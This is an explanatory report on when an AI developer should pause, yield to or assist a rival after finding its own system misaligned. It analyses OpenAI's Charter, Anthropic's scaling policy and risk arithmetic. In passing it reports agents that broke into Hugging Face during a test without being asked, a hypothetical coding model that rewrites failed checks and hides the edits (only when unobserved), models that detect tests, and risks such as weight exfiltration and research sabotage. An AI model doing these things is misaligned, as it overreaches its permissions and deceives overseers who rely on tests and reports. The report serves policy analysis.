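# When an AI developer should hold back its own system and let a competitor go first

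## What does it mean for an AI developer to defer to a competitor?

An AI developer defers, or yields, to a competitor when it stops work on its own system and accepts that a particular rival will probably deploy a comparable one first. Developers usually consider this when tests have shown that their system does not reliably do what they intend, and they doubt they can fix it in time. Unlike a developer that is only delaying, which may still hope to finish first, a developer that defers has concluded that letting the rival go first is less dangerous.

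Only a few companies face this choice. The industry calls the most capable AI systems of the day "frontier" systems, and a frontier developer is a company that builds them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A 2025 California statute, reproduced by CounselStack, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Among these companies, the leader is the one ahead in capability and the laggard is the one behind it. Lead time is how long the laggard would need to reach the leader's present capability.

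### Alignment and deployment

Alignment is how far an AI system's behaviour and aims match what its developers and users intend. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define it more strictly in *Against racing to AGI*, counting a system as aligned only if it acts as its users or designers intend. A misaligned system departs from those intentions in ways that matter. For example, an assistant that conceals a wrong sum to pass a check is misaligned, while one that simply gets the sum wrong has made an error. Developers mostly encounter misalignment as a matter of degree. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in 2026 of "various degrees of misalignment" in his company's unreleased models (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*).

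How much harm misalignment can do depends on how capable the system is. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was small. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. On this view, a fault that a developer can tolerate in one generation of systems may be intolerable in the next, even if the rate of bad behaviour has not changed.

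Deployment means putting a system to use. External deployment is use by customers. Apollo Research (2025), a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, defines internal deployment as access or use by the developing organisation alone. The danger may start before release. A frontier system's most consequential work may well be internal, because developers use their newest systems to write code, run experiments and help build the next system.

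METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists several things that can go wrong at that stage, including sabotage of further AI research, the copying of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) off the company's machines, and the recruitment of human supporters by persuasion or coercion. METR, which evaluates frontier systems, adds that some of this could happen during training, too early for a pre-release test to help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risk, describes a related worry that a system widely used inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. If that happened, the fault would persist in later systems.

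Developers and lawmakers have partly accepted that an AI model can pose risks even if it is never released. In a reply published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), OpenAI wrote that models at "Critical", its top risk level, need extra safeguards during development, whether or not it releases them. The California statute covers catastrophic risk from a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

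### The possible responses, in order of cost

Yielding to a competitor is one of the more drastic ways a developer can respond to a bad alignment finding. The table lists the possible responses by how much the developer gives up, from least to most.

| Response | What the developer gives up | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Fix and retest | Staff time and computing power, often for weeks | Internal use, other training, release plans |
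| Release to few users | Most of the system's early revenue | Internal use, work on the successor |
| Withhold release | All outside revenue from the system | Internal use, unless the developer ends that too |
| Stop training | Part or all of its lead | Use of older systems, rivals' work |
| Yield to a rival | The chance to go first, and control over how the first such system behaves | The rival's work |
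| Assist the rival | Staff, computing power, money or research, and with them much of its ability to resume | The rival's work, probably faster |

In the rest of this report, stopping means halting the training or deployment of one's own system, whatever rivals do. Withholding a release counts, and a stop can be partial. Yielding means stopping so that a particular rival can go first. Assisting means yielding and also giving that rival some of one's own resources. In its 2018 Charter, the best-known text on the subject, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) before it did.

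That promise covers a case where OpenAI is behind, so yielding would mean giving up an attempt to catch up. Yielding is harder for a leader, which has to stop and let a competitor overtake it even though it has a working system and its investors know that.

Developers have used the responses that sacrifice less. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models that November. Even these responses can shrink a developer's lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a post in which Amodei wrote that holding back one model, Mythos, from February to June had probably used up a large part of a lead of several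 months.

Withholding a release may do little about misalignment if the developer keeps using the system internally, even though it looks like a bigger sacrifice than fixing the system. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* describes a company that first uses a system internally to automate AI research, which lets that system shape the aims of a stronger successor. By the time anyone considers releasing the successor, those aims are already in place, and a capable enough successor could look safe in tests. A long gap between internal and public systems also leaves outsiders with less understanding of what the technology can do. The piece tentatively advises against delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down too.

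The author accepts some of the replies to this. Withholding a system keeps it from criminals in the near term and prevents competitors from using it in their own research. Delaying release may also be a first step towards delaying the rest. Still, on either camp's view, a developer worried about misalignment has to ask what its system is doing inside the company.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Eli Lifland (2026) modelled a six-week delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, while other research continued. The delay put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. He also estimated that keeping each new AI system out of capability research for its first 14 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if the developer followed the rule throughout. These estimates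 come from one model and are very uncertain, but they show that the length of a pause is a poor measure of its effect.

### One finding, two verdicts

A bad finding about a developer's own system is not by itself a reason to let a competitor go first. In an invented case, the leading developer, Alder, is five months ahead of Birch. In 12 of 1,000 test runs, Alder's new coding system rewrites a check it has failed so that the check passes, and leaves the change out of its report. Alder's engineers trace the behaviour to a flaw in training and expect to retrain and retest the system in three weeks, which would still leave Alder ahead.

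The repair is clearly worth making because it requires few resources, can be finished within the lead time, and would fix a fault that could do real damage in a system that helps to build its successor. The case for assisting Birch is far weaker. Birch trains its system in much the same way as Alder and has tested it less, so its system may well have the same fault without anyone looking for it. If Alder sent Birch its staff and computers, it would speed up the arrival of a system it knows almost nothing about.

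In a different version of the case, three rounds of retraining bring the rate down to 1 in 1,000, but Alder's testers discover that the remaining cases occur only when the system has no sign that anyone is watching. Meanwhile, Birch has let in outside examiners, who looked for this behaviour with good methods and did not find it. Yielding is now a serious option, partly because of what Alder knows about its own system and partly because of what it knows about Birch's.

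### Safe enough, or safer than the alternative?

The case raises two questions that people often confuse: whether a system is safe enough in itself (absolute safety), and whether the world would be safer if someone else deployed first (comparative safety). A system with a one-in-fifty chance of causing a catastrophe fails any sensible absolute standard, but it is still the safer option if the only alternative is a rival's system with a one-in-ten chance.

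A developer can make two mistakes here. It may see that its own system is unsafe and conclude that it should yield, without considering who would go first instead. Or it may see that its competitor is worse and treat that as permission to deploy, even though a one-in-fifty risk is still appalling and it might have been able to fix its own system first.

Anthropic's framework now puts more weight on how much risk the company's systems add to the risk from other developers. The first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the 2026 version, Anthropic says that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers, and it allows for "marginal risk analysis", an argument that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other systems unavoidably pose. The company also commits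 to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. Its board and its oversight trust must approve any decision to go ahead in which the marginal argument plays a major part.

The word "unavoidably" matters because the comparison is fair only if rivals will deploy whatever the developer does, so that their risk is fixed. If the developer's conduct affects what rivals do, going ahead may help create the danger that the developer cites as its excuse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the latter view of competition between states, arguing that cooperation and deterrence can change whether an opponent races.

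### Why one stop does not end the risk

If Alder stops altogether, its own system no longer adds to the danger unless someone steals the weights. But Birch keeps working, and after about five months it has a system as capable as the one Alder shelved. Alder must then resume or accept that Birch will go first, so a stop that lasts longer than Alder's lead becomes yielding, even if nobody chose to yield.

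Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's estimate that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If one American company stops alone, the company that takes its place is therefore quite likely to be a domestic rival. Anthropic says it won't promise unconditionally to pause because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on frontier systems.

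But the laggard's speed depends partly on the leader's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow American work, for instance by training on the outputs of American models. A leader that stops releasing models gives its followers less to learn from. In the article's scenarios, American developers slow down together. If only one company stopped, the effect would be smaller because followers could still learn from the others.

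People who accept most of these facts still disagree about what to do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and prefers to slow down, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate.

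A single developer deciding whether to defer after a bad test result has to compare its own system with a rival's, which it usually cannot examine. It also has to judge how much its evidence is worth. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. If the developer wants its restraint to influence anyone else, it has to make its promise credible. When Anthropic moved a training run from November 2026 to January, Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the run begin.

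## What have developers promised to do?

OpenAI's 2018 Charter still contains the clearest written promise by an AI developer to yield to a competitor. Anthropic has since made narrower promises, which depend on how far ahead it is and how careful its rivals are. In November 2026 the heads of both companies described conditions under which they would not build the most advanced AI. Almost none of these promises deals directly with a developer that has found its own system misaligned.

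### The stop-and-assist clause

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project comes close to building AGI first. The promise covers only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project." OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the final stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. With one fewer competitor, the leading developer can be more careful.

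The clause applies when a suitable rival gets close to AGI first, whether or not OpenAI's own system is flawed. OpenAI would have to help that rival even if its own system were perfectly aligned. If no suitable rival were close, the clause would require nothing of OpenAI, even if its system were badly misaligned. The clause therefore doesn't help a developer decide what to do about a bad test result.

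The Charter does not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". "Value-aligned" probably describes the people who run the project, since the clause concerns projects that have not yet built AGI. The rest of the Charter suggests that the relevant values include sharing the benefits of AGI with everyone and not using it to harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. On this reading, a rival that tests its systems thoroughly but means to keep the resulting power for itself would be safety-conscious but not value-aligned, so OpenAI's commitment would not cover it. A government programme could also count as a "project".

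OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical example of "close" and left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. Success means building AGI, which the Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter does not specify who would estimate the chance.

Two years is also a long time compared with the gaps between leading developers. Suppose a rival has a constant monthly chance of reaching AGI, giving it a 60% chance over two years. OpenAI is identical but four months behind, so it has that monthly chance for only 20 of the 24 months. Its chance over the two years is 1 − 0.4^(20/24), or about 53%. Both projects pass the example test, so OpenAI's obligation depends on the words "before we do". It is unclear whether a four-month lead, which neither side can measure well, obliges OpenAI to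 stop competing.

The Charter also doesn't list what OpenAI would hand over. Assisting could mean sharing safety research, lending engineers or turning over whole data centres, which differ enormously in cost. OpenAI planned to settle the terms by agreement, so the rival would have to consent, and it may not want a competitor's staff in its laboratories. OpenAI also has obligations to Microsoft, a long-standing investor that has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and may commercialise AGI independently. If OpenAI stopped competing, Microsoft could therefore continue with much of OpenAI's research.

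Finally, the Charter does not specify who inside OpenAI "we" refers to, so it is unclear who would make the decision. This hardly mattered in 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with a single board, but it matters more now that the organisation includes a company with outside investors.

### What has happened to the clause since 2018

OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal and AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, quotes the company's assurance that all investors and employees signed agreements putting OpenAI's obligation to the Charter first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake as a result. An investor in the subsidiary would therefore have had weak grounds for complaint if OpenAI had stopped competing.

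The signatories asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI's charitable purpose, to stop a restructuring that would have moved control from the nonprofit to a new for-profit company. They listed the stop-and-assist clause as one of six safeguards at stake and marked its future as "Unknown" because OpenAI had not said publicly whether the new company would honour it.

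The attorneys general rejected OpenAI's original plan and accepted a compromise in October 2025. OpenAI kept its Charter, including the clause on assisting a competitor. The nonprofit appoints the directors of the new company and can dismiss them, and its mission takes precedence over profit on questions of safety and security. A four-member committee of the nonprofit's board can also halt the release of a model, though it would have to be willing to block a product worth billions of dollars. Assisting a competitor would go well beyond withholding a release, since it would commit the company's staff and assets.

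In April 2026 Altman published a new set of principles. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) says that OpenAI emphasized safety, long-term risks and the development of AGI in its 2018 Charter, but now describes AI more as a tool that is already changing work, education and administration, and opposes the concentration of power in a few companies. heise does not report that OpenAI withdrew the clause, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026.

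OpenAI's change in outlook may matter more than the survival of the clause's text. The clause rests on the idea that having fewer competitors late in AI development makes the outcome safer. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI now favours a competitive ecosystem, with developers working together on common standards, over a race with a single winner. A company that holds this view has a principled reason, as well as a commercial one, to avoid using the clause.

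### Should OpenAI already have yielded to Anthropic?

In *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors*, skandium argues that OpenAI should act on the clause now and leave the race to Anthropic, because Anthropic is the kind of project the Charter describes. As evidence, skandium cites Anthropic's safety-focused culture and its use of Constitutional AI, a training method in which a written set of principles guides the model's behaviour. On this view, honouring the Charter would show that OpenAI puts safety above competition.

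Altman's own forecast gives the argument some support. *Not for Private Gain* quotes his prediction that AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029, little more than two years after he and Brockman published their November post. If one of the leading developers will probably reach AGI by then, and they are only a few months apart, Anthropic's chance of reaching it within two years may well be close to even.

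But the same forecast applies to OpenAI. The clause requires the rival to come close first, and OpenAI can reply that it is at least level with Anthropic. It can also question whether Anthropic is value-aligned. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026, so it too now has public shareholders to satisfy. And OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival developers follow comparable standards, NDTV Profit reports, so it can hardly certify a competitor as safety-conscious.

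The reply about who is closer to AGI is the hardest to answer, because the wording of the clause supports it and outsiders cannot establish the facts. The doubts about Anthropic are weaker. OpenAI promised to assist a safety-conscious project, which need not be flawless. If OpenAI lacks information about a rival, it can ask for it, and presumably would want to if it took the clause seriously.

### The merger talks of November 2023

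OpenAI's board considered a merger with Anthropic after dismissing Altman in November 2023. Within days of the dismissal, The Information and Reuters reported that directors had approached Amodei about replacing Altman as chief executive and possibly merging the two companies, and that Amodei had declined both. Ilya Sutskever, a director at the time who opposed a merger, testified in 2025 that the board had discussed one with Anthropic's leaders, but that he did not know which side had made the first approach.

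The merger talks between OpenAI and Anthropic are the closest example of the clause in practice, but they were hardly an application of it. They grew out of a dispute over who should run OpenAI. The clause is about a developer that has fallen behind helping the leader, whereas OpenAI would have been merging with a company generally thought at the time to be behind it.

The episode does show how hard it could be for a board to keep a promise to assist a competitor, because employees can go elsewhere instead of helping. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman, and he was back within days.

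### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, included a commitment to pause, but the company had always kept the right to revise it, including when other developers did not adhere to similar commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) separates what the company expects to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix sets out what the company will do in three competitive situations. The wording is nearly unchanged in version 3.4, published in July 2026.

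In the first situation, Anthropic is ahead. It has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, and it has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in this case until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has "a significant lead", which the policy does not define in months.

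Anthropic has promised to delay for roughly as long as its lead lasts and to use that time to work on safety. Delaying any longer would mean letting a competitor overtake it, which this promise does not require.

In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have highly capable models, or soon will, can make strong arguments that their own catastrophic risks are contained. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and to delay until it can. It makes no exception for losing its lead. If all these competitors were demonstrably safe and Anthropic's own system were not, Anthropic would in effect have to yield to them because of its own system's risks. However, the condition covers all such competitors, so Anthropic is released from the promise if even one of them cannot make strong arguments that its risks are contained.

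Anthropic promises less in the third situation. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Neither of the two commitments to delay applies when several developers are close together and at least one is careless. This may well be the most likely situation, given how small the leads are among American companies. Anthropic (2026) stresses that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and in the policy it says it would "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety in cases the appendix does not cover. But this gives competitors little to rely on, because it does not commit Anthropic to pausing.

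The words "highly capable" further narrow the two commitments to delay. In version 3.1, a model qualified if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also qualified if AI progress was twice as fast as expected without significant AI contributions to research, and automated research was a plausible cause of much of the doubling. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with effective scale, a measure that combines increases in computing power with improvements in algorithmic efficiency. If effective scale would normally grow ninefold in a year, doubled progress would mean two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

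Anthropic revised the definition in version 3.4. The company no longer considers the threshold crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It says the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend may simply continue. The commitments to delay might therefore not apply even if AI systems took over a large share of research while other sources of progress ran out.

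Anthropic itself judges whether any of these conditions holds. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, interprets the policy and approves the relevant development and deployment decisions. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's oversight trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, though it describes many of the later changes as clarifications.

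The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI promised to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

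This provision gives OpenAI a reason to relax its standards if a careless rival has a dangerous product, whereas the Charter gives it a reason to stop if a careful rival is close to AGI. OpenAI would have to know which kind of rival it was facing. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would slow development "when necessary" and called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

| Promise | Trigger | Action | Who decides | Way out |
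|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A value-aligned, safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI first | Stop competing and assist the rival | OpenAI, with terms agreed case by case | OpenAI judges that the rival is unsuitable or not closer |
| Anthropic's policy, when it leads | A highly capable model, and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon | Delay until there is a strong safety argument | Anthropic | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
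| Anthropic's policy, when rivals are safe | Strong evidence that all relevant rivals can show their risks are contained | Delay until its protections match or exceed theirs | Anthropic | One relevant rival cannot show this |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may ease its own requirements | OpenAI | Easing is optional, and OpenAI must first meet its own conditions |

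### Two promises to stop altogether

On 30 November 2026, the day Anthropic announced a delay to its next training run, Amodei added a promise to his case against a pause. He wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not say how likely this was or what evidence would change his mind.

Amodei's promise is also about AI in general. It does not cover a company that believes safe AI is possible but finds that its own latest system is unsafe, or that a rival is better placed to build a safe one. Those are the cases in which yielding would make sense. If Anthropic concluded that nobody could build AI safely, it would have no reason to help a competitor and would presumably want everyone to stop.

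In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei explains neither why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely nor why he expects to notice if it can't. The second omission weakens the promise more. A company tends to be slow to give up a belief that its strategy and revenue depend on, so a promise to act if that belief changes means little unless the company says in advance what would change its mind.

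Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", which means setting an example that other companies feel pressure to follow. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, a common excuse for racing. He says the strategy works best for a company in the lead but still works to some extent for one that is behind. If so, Anthropic would keep some influence after falling behind, and it would lose somewhat less by yielding than people often assume. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

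OpenAI's statement came hours later and concerned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. Unlike Anthropic's commitments, this one has no stated exception for a careless rival, and OpenAI thinks every frontier developer should be willing to make it. The commitment could apply even to a perfectly aligned system, which Altman and Brockman argue might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

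OpenAI also proposes limits that developers would agree on together, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). It suggests setting the steps using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If the probabilities a model gives to each correct next word have a geometric mean of one in eight, its perplexity is 8.

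Perplexity can help rank systems by capability, but it doesn't measure what they will do with that capability. Two models could have the same score while only one deceives its users. OpenAI partly addresses this by focusing its criteria for passing the first threshold on monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing. Models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, according to NDTV Profit. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Neither NDTV Profit nor Republic World reports a perplexity score or level of monitorability at which a developer would have to stop.

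## When does yielding make the outcome safer?

Yielding makes a catastrophe less likely when deploying a developer's own system would be more dangerous than what would probably happen if the developer stood aside. To judge this, the developer has to estimate whether its rival would deploy anyway, how dangerous the rival's system would be, and whether the rival would take more care if it had less competition. Yielding can be right even when the rival's system is currently riskier, because the rival may slow down when it faces less competition.

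### Comparing the risks

The following rule is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. A developer should yield if:

own risk > (chance that the rival deploys × rival's risk) + (chance that nobody deploys × remaining risk) + premium for being first

Own risk is the chance that deploying the developer's system causes a catastrophe, after any repairs it can make before its lead runs out. The rival's risk is the same chance for the rival's system when the rival deploys it. Some risk remains even if neither company deploys, for example because someone could steal a model's weights. The premium is the extra risk of catastrophe that the developer would accept in order to go first. It covers the good the developer expects to do with its lead and the harm it fears from a rival whose system works as the rival intends. The terms to the right of the inequality sign add up to the threshold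 for yielding.

Suppose a developer puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 25%. If it yields, it expects an 80% chance that the rival deploys and a 20% chance that nobody does, in which case the remaining risk is 2%. Its premium is 5 percentage points. If the rival keeps up its pace, the threshold is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 2 + 5, or 25.4%. The developer's own risk of 20% is below that, so it should go on.

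But the rival may have been hurrying only because it had a competitor. If it uses the extra time to cut its risk to 15%, the threshold drops to 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 2 + 5, or 17.4%, and the developer should yield. In both cases, the rival's system is the more dangerous one when the developer decides. With the other numbers unchanged, yielding is right if the rival's risk ends up below 18.25%.

The developer can't be sure that the rival will slow down. If the rival will either cut its risk to 15% or leave it at 25%, the developer needs to be at least 67.5% confident of the cut before it yields.

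Amodei gives a reason to think yielding could reduce the risk. He argues that the risk from building AI depends on how carefully developers train and inspect their systems and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. This applies to a rival's system as much as to one's own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe one way that speed adds to the risk. If development runs twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

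Without the premium, the first threshold in this example would be 20.4%, and the developer would be almost indifferent between continuing and yielding. The premium is the number a developer has most reason to exaggerate, because a sincere belief that it would use its lead well is hard to separate from its interest in making money. The financial pressure is considerable. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) links roughly 40% of the stock market to expectations about AI. The estimate of the developer's own risk has to come from tests, and it should change as new results arrive.

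### How harm arises

The rule assumes that only one of the two systems will matter, which is correct if the first one deployed determines the outcome. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the game theory of AI development, assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat later ones or prevent anyone from building them. An aligned winner would then protect the world from the rival's 25% risk as well as its own. This is the best safety reason for a developer to go first.

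If any one failure can cause a catastrophe, going first doesn't protect anyone. Suppose the developer's system has a 20% chance of failing, the rival's has a 25% chance, and the failures are independent. If both deploy, the chance that both are safe is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, so the risk of catastrophe is 40%. If only the rival deploys, the risk is 25%. Yielding lowers the risk by 15 percentage points, even though the rival's system is more dangerous and the rival hasn't slowed down. A comment under the post points out that if the loser's misaligned system can also cause a catastrophe, pausing can be the better choice for each side whatever the other does, provided the risk is high enough.

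The benefit of yielding depends on whether the two systems would fail independently, and they may not. Alder and Birch, the invented companies from earlier, train their systems in much the same way, so the systems may share a fault. In the extreme case, Alder's system would fail only where Birch's would too. Deploying both would then carry a 25% risk, the same as deploying Birch's alone, so Alder would achieve nothing by stopping unless Birch slowed down. A developer therefore has a stronger reason to yield if the fault is unique to its system than if it is common across the industry.

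The risk may also depend only on the most advanced system, because existing defences can cope with everything weaker. In that case, a laggard that stops reduces the risk only if the leader responds by taking more care. If the leader stops, the frontier drops to its rival's level until the rival catches up. By stopping, Alder would give the world about five more months, which would be valuable only if someone used them, for example to improve defences or advance safety research.

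The table applies the same numbers to each case. It leaves out the premium and assumes that the rival is certain to deploy.

| How harm arises | Risk if the developer goes on | Risk if the developer yields |
|---|---|---|
| The first deployer decides everything, and the developer would be first | 20% | 25%, or 15% if the rival slows down |
| Any one failure is enough, and failures are independent | 40% | 25%, or 15% if the rival slows down |
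| The most advanced system sets the risk, and the developer is ahead | 20% while it stays ahead | Lower until the rival catches up, then 25%, or 15% if the rival slows down |
| The most advanced system sets the risk, and the developer is behind | 25% | 25%, or 15% if the rival slows down |

The first row depends on whether the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the whole world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that arriving first would be enough, because a developer might have to be many steps ahead and competitors can catch up by imitating or stealing its models. They rate AI companies' security against theft at two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five would keep out the best-resourced states. They accept that AI systems improving their own successors could quickly open up a large gap, but argue that such rapid progress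 would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI.

They also point out that even if the first AGI is aligned, a later and more powerful system could be misaligned. If they are right on both counts, a careful winner could do little to protect against everyone else's mistakes, and a developer should give more weight to the cases in which a second dangerous system adds to the risk.

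### Pausing from behind

A developer that is behind has a reason to yield even if it has found no fault in its own system. *Pause from behind losing heroically*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines two developers racing to build superintelligence. The winner either gains control of the world or loses control of its system, which then kills everyone. The longer the winner pauses to work on safety, the less likely it is to lose control. A laggard that can't win can still affect whether the leader hurries, so it should stop and make sure the leader knows it has time to pause.

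The argument requires four things to be true of the laggard:

- It can't catch up while both developers keep their present speed.
- The leader won't slow down out of caution by enough for the laggard to overtake.
- The laggard would rather lose and survive than see AI take over.
- Whoever first reaches some critical level of capability will control the world, so second place is worth nothing.

Stopping is worthwhile for the laggard even if the leader probably won't pause in response. If there is a 30% chance that the leader pauses, and a pause would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, then stopping reduces the risk by 3 points on average. Stopping doesn't sacrifice a win, since the laggard could not have won the race anyway. It is still worthwhile if the laggard thinks the risk is low, because a small reduction is better than none.

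The leader should then pause as well if three conditions hold. It must be able to tell if the laggard resumes. The laggard must be unable to catch up after resuming, as long as the leader resumes too. Finally, no new technical approach that would let the laggard overtake the leader can emerge during the pause. The leader doesn't have to trust the laggard to stay paused, because the leader can resume too. How long the leader pauses depends on how many months of delay it would accept for a given reduction in risk.

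Real developers will meet these conditions only partly, but the argument can still hold. Suppose the laggard has a 10% chance of winning, and the risks are still 20% for its own system and 25% for the leader's. If both race, the overall risk is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 25, or 24.5%. If the laggard stops, and there is an even chance that the leader responds by cutting its risk to 15%, the overall risk is 20%. The laggard would be giving up a 10% chance of winning to remove 4.5 points of risk, so it should stop unless its premium for being first is above 45 points, which would be extraordinary. If its chance of winning were 40%, a premium above 7.5 points would justify racing.

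The condition that second place is worth nothing is the least realistic at present. The post concedes that a second-rate superintelligence could be extremely useful if progress were gradual and defence were easier than attack. AI companies that are behind can also earn a great deal of money, and they can catch up. Most people thought Anthropic was behind OpenAI in November 2023, yet by 2026 a critic could argue that OpenAI should yield to Anthropic. If Anthropic had stopped in 2023 because it thought it could not win, it would probably have been mistaken.

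A laggard may also think the leader is so bad that it would prefer an AI takeover to the leader winning. The laggard would then have no reason to make the leader's victory safer. Few people would say this about another American company, but some might say it about a hostile state.

If the leader doesn't slow down after a laggard yields, the laggard has lost nothing unless it had a real chance of winning. The leader is less likely to slow down if a third company is close behind it. With more than two developers, everyone except the leader has to pause, which the author accepts may be much harder to achieve. Trying to create the conditions for yielding can also be dangerous. For example, a leader could race harder to put itself out of reach, but this would add to the risk if the laggard then refused to stop. The author recommends yielding only when the laggard's position is already hopeless.

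*Pause from behind losing heroically* now opens with an edit, dated 24 May 2026, that gives up most of its argument. The edit warns that AI progress may not be smooth enough for the scenario to play out, and that a short pause seems far too little to solve alignment. The first problem weakens the argument more, because if capabilities can jump, a laggard can't know that it has lost and a leader can't know that it is safe to wait. The second makes a pause less useful but not harmful, because a laggard with no chance of winning still gains from a small reduction in risk.

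### Would the least careful developers set the pace?

A serious argument for a careful developer staying in front is that less careful ones will go first if it stops. GovAI reports that this collective action problem was Anthropic's main justification for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A passage quoted in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong raises the similar worry that voluntary commitments and even regulation might be too hard to enforce on everyone and so bind only responsible developers.

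The rule supports this argument when the rival is reckless. If the rival's risk were 40% and it did not intend to slow down, the threshold for yielding would be 37.4%, so a developer with a 20% risk should carry on. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

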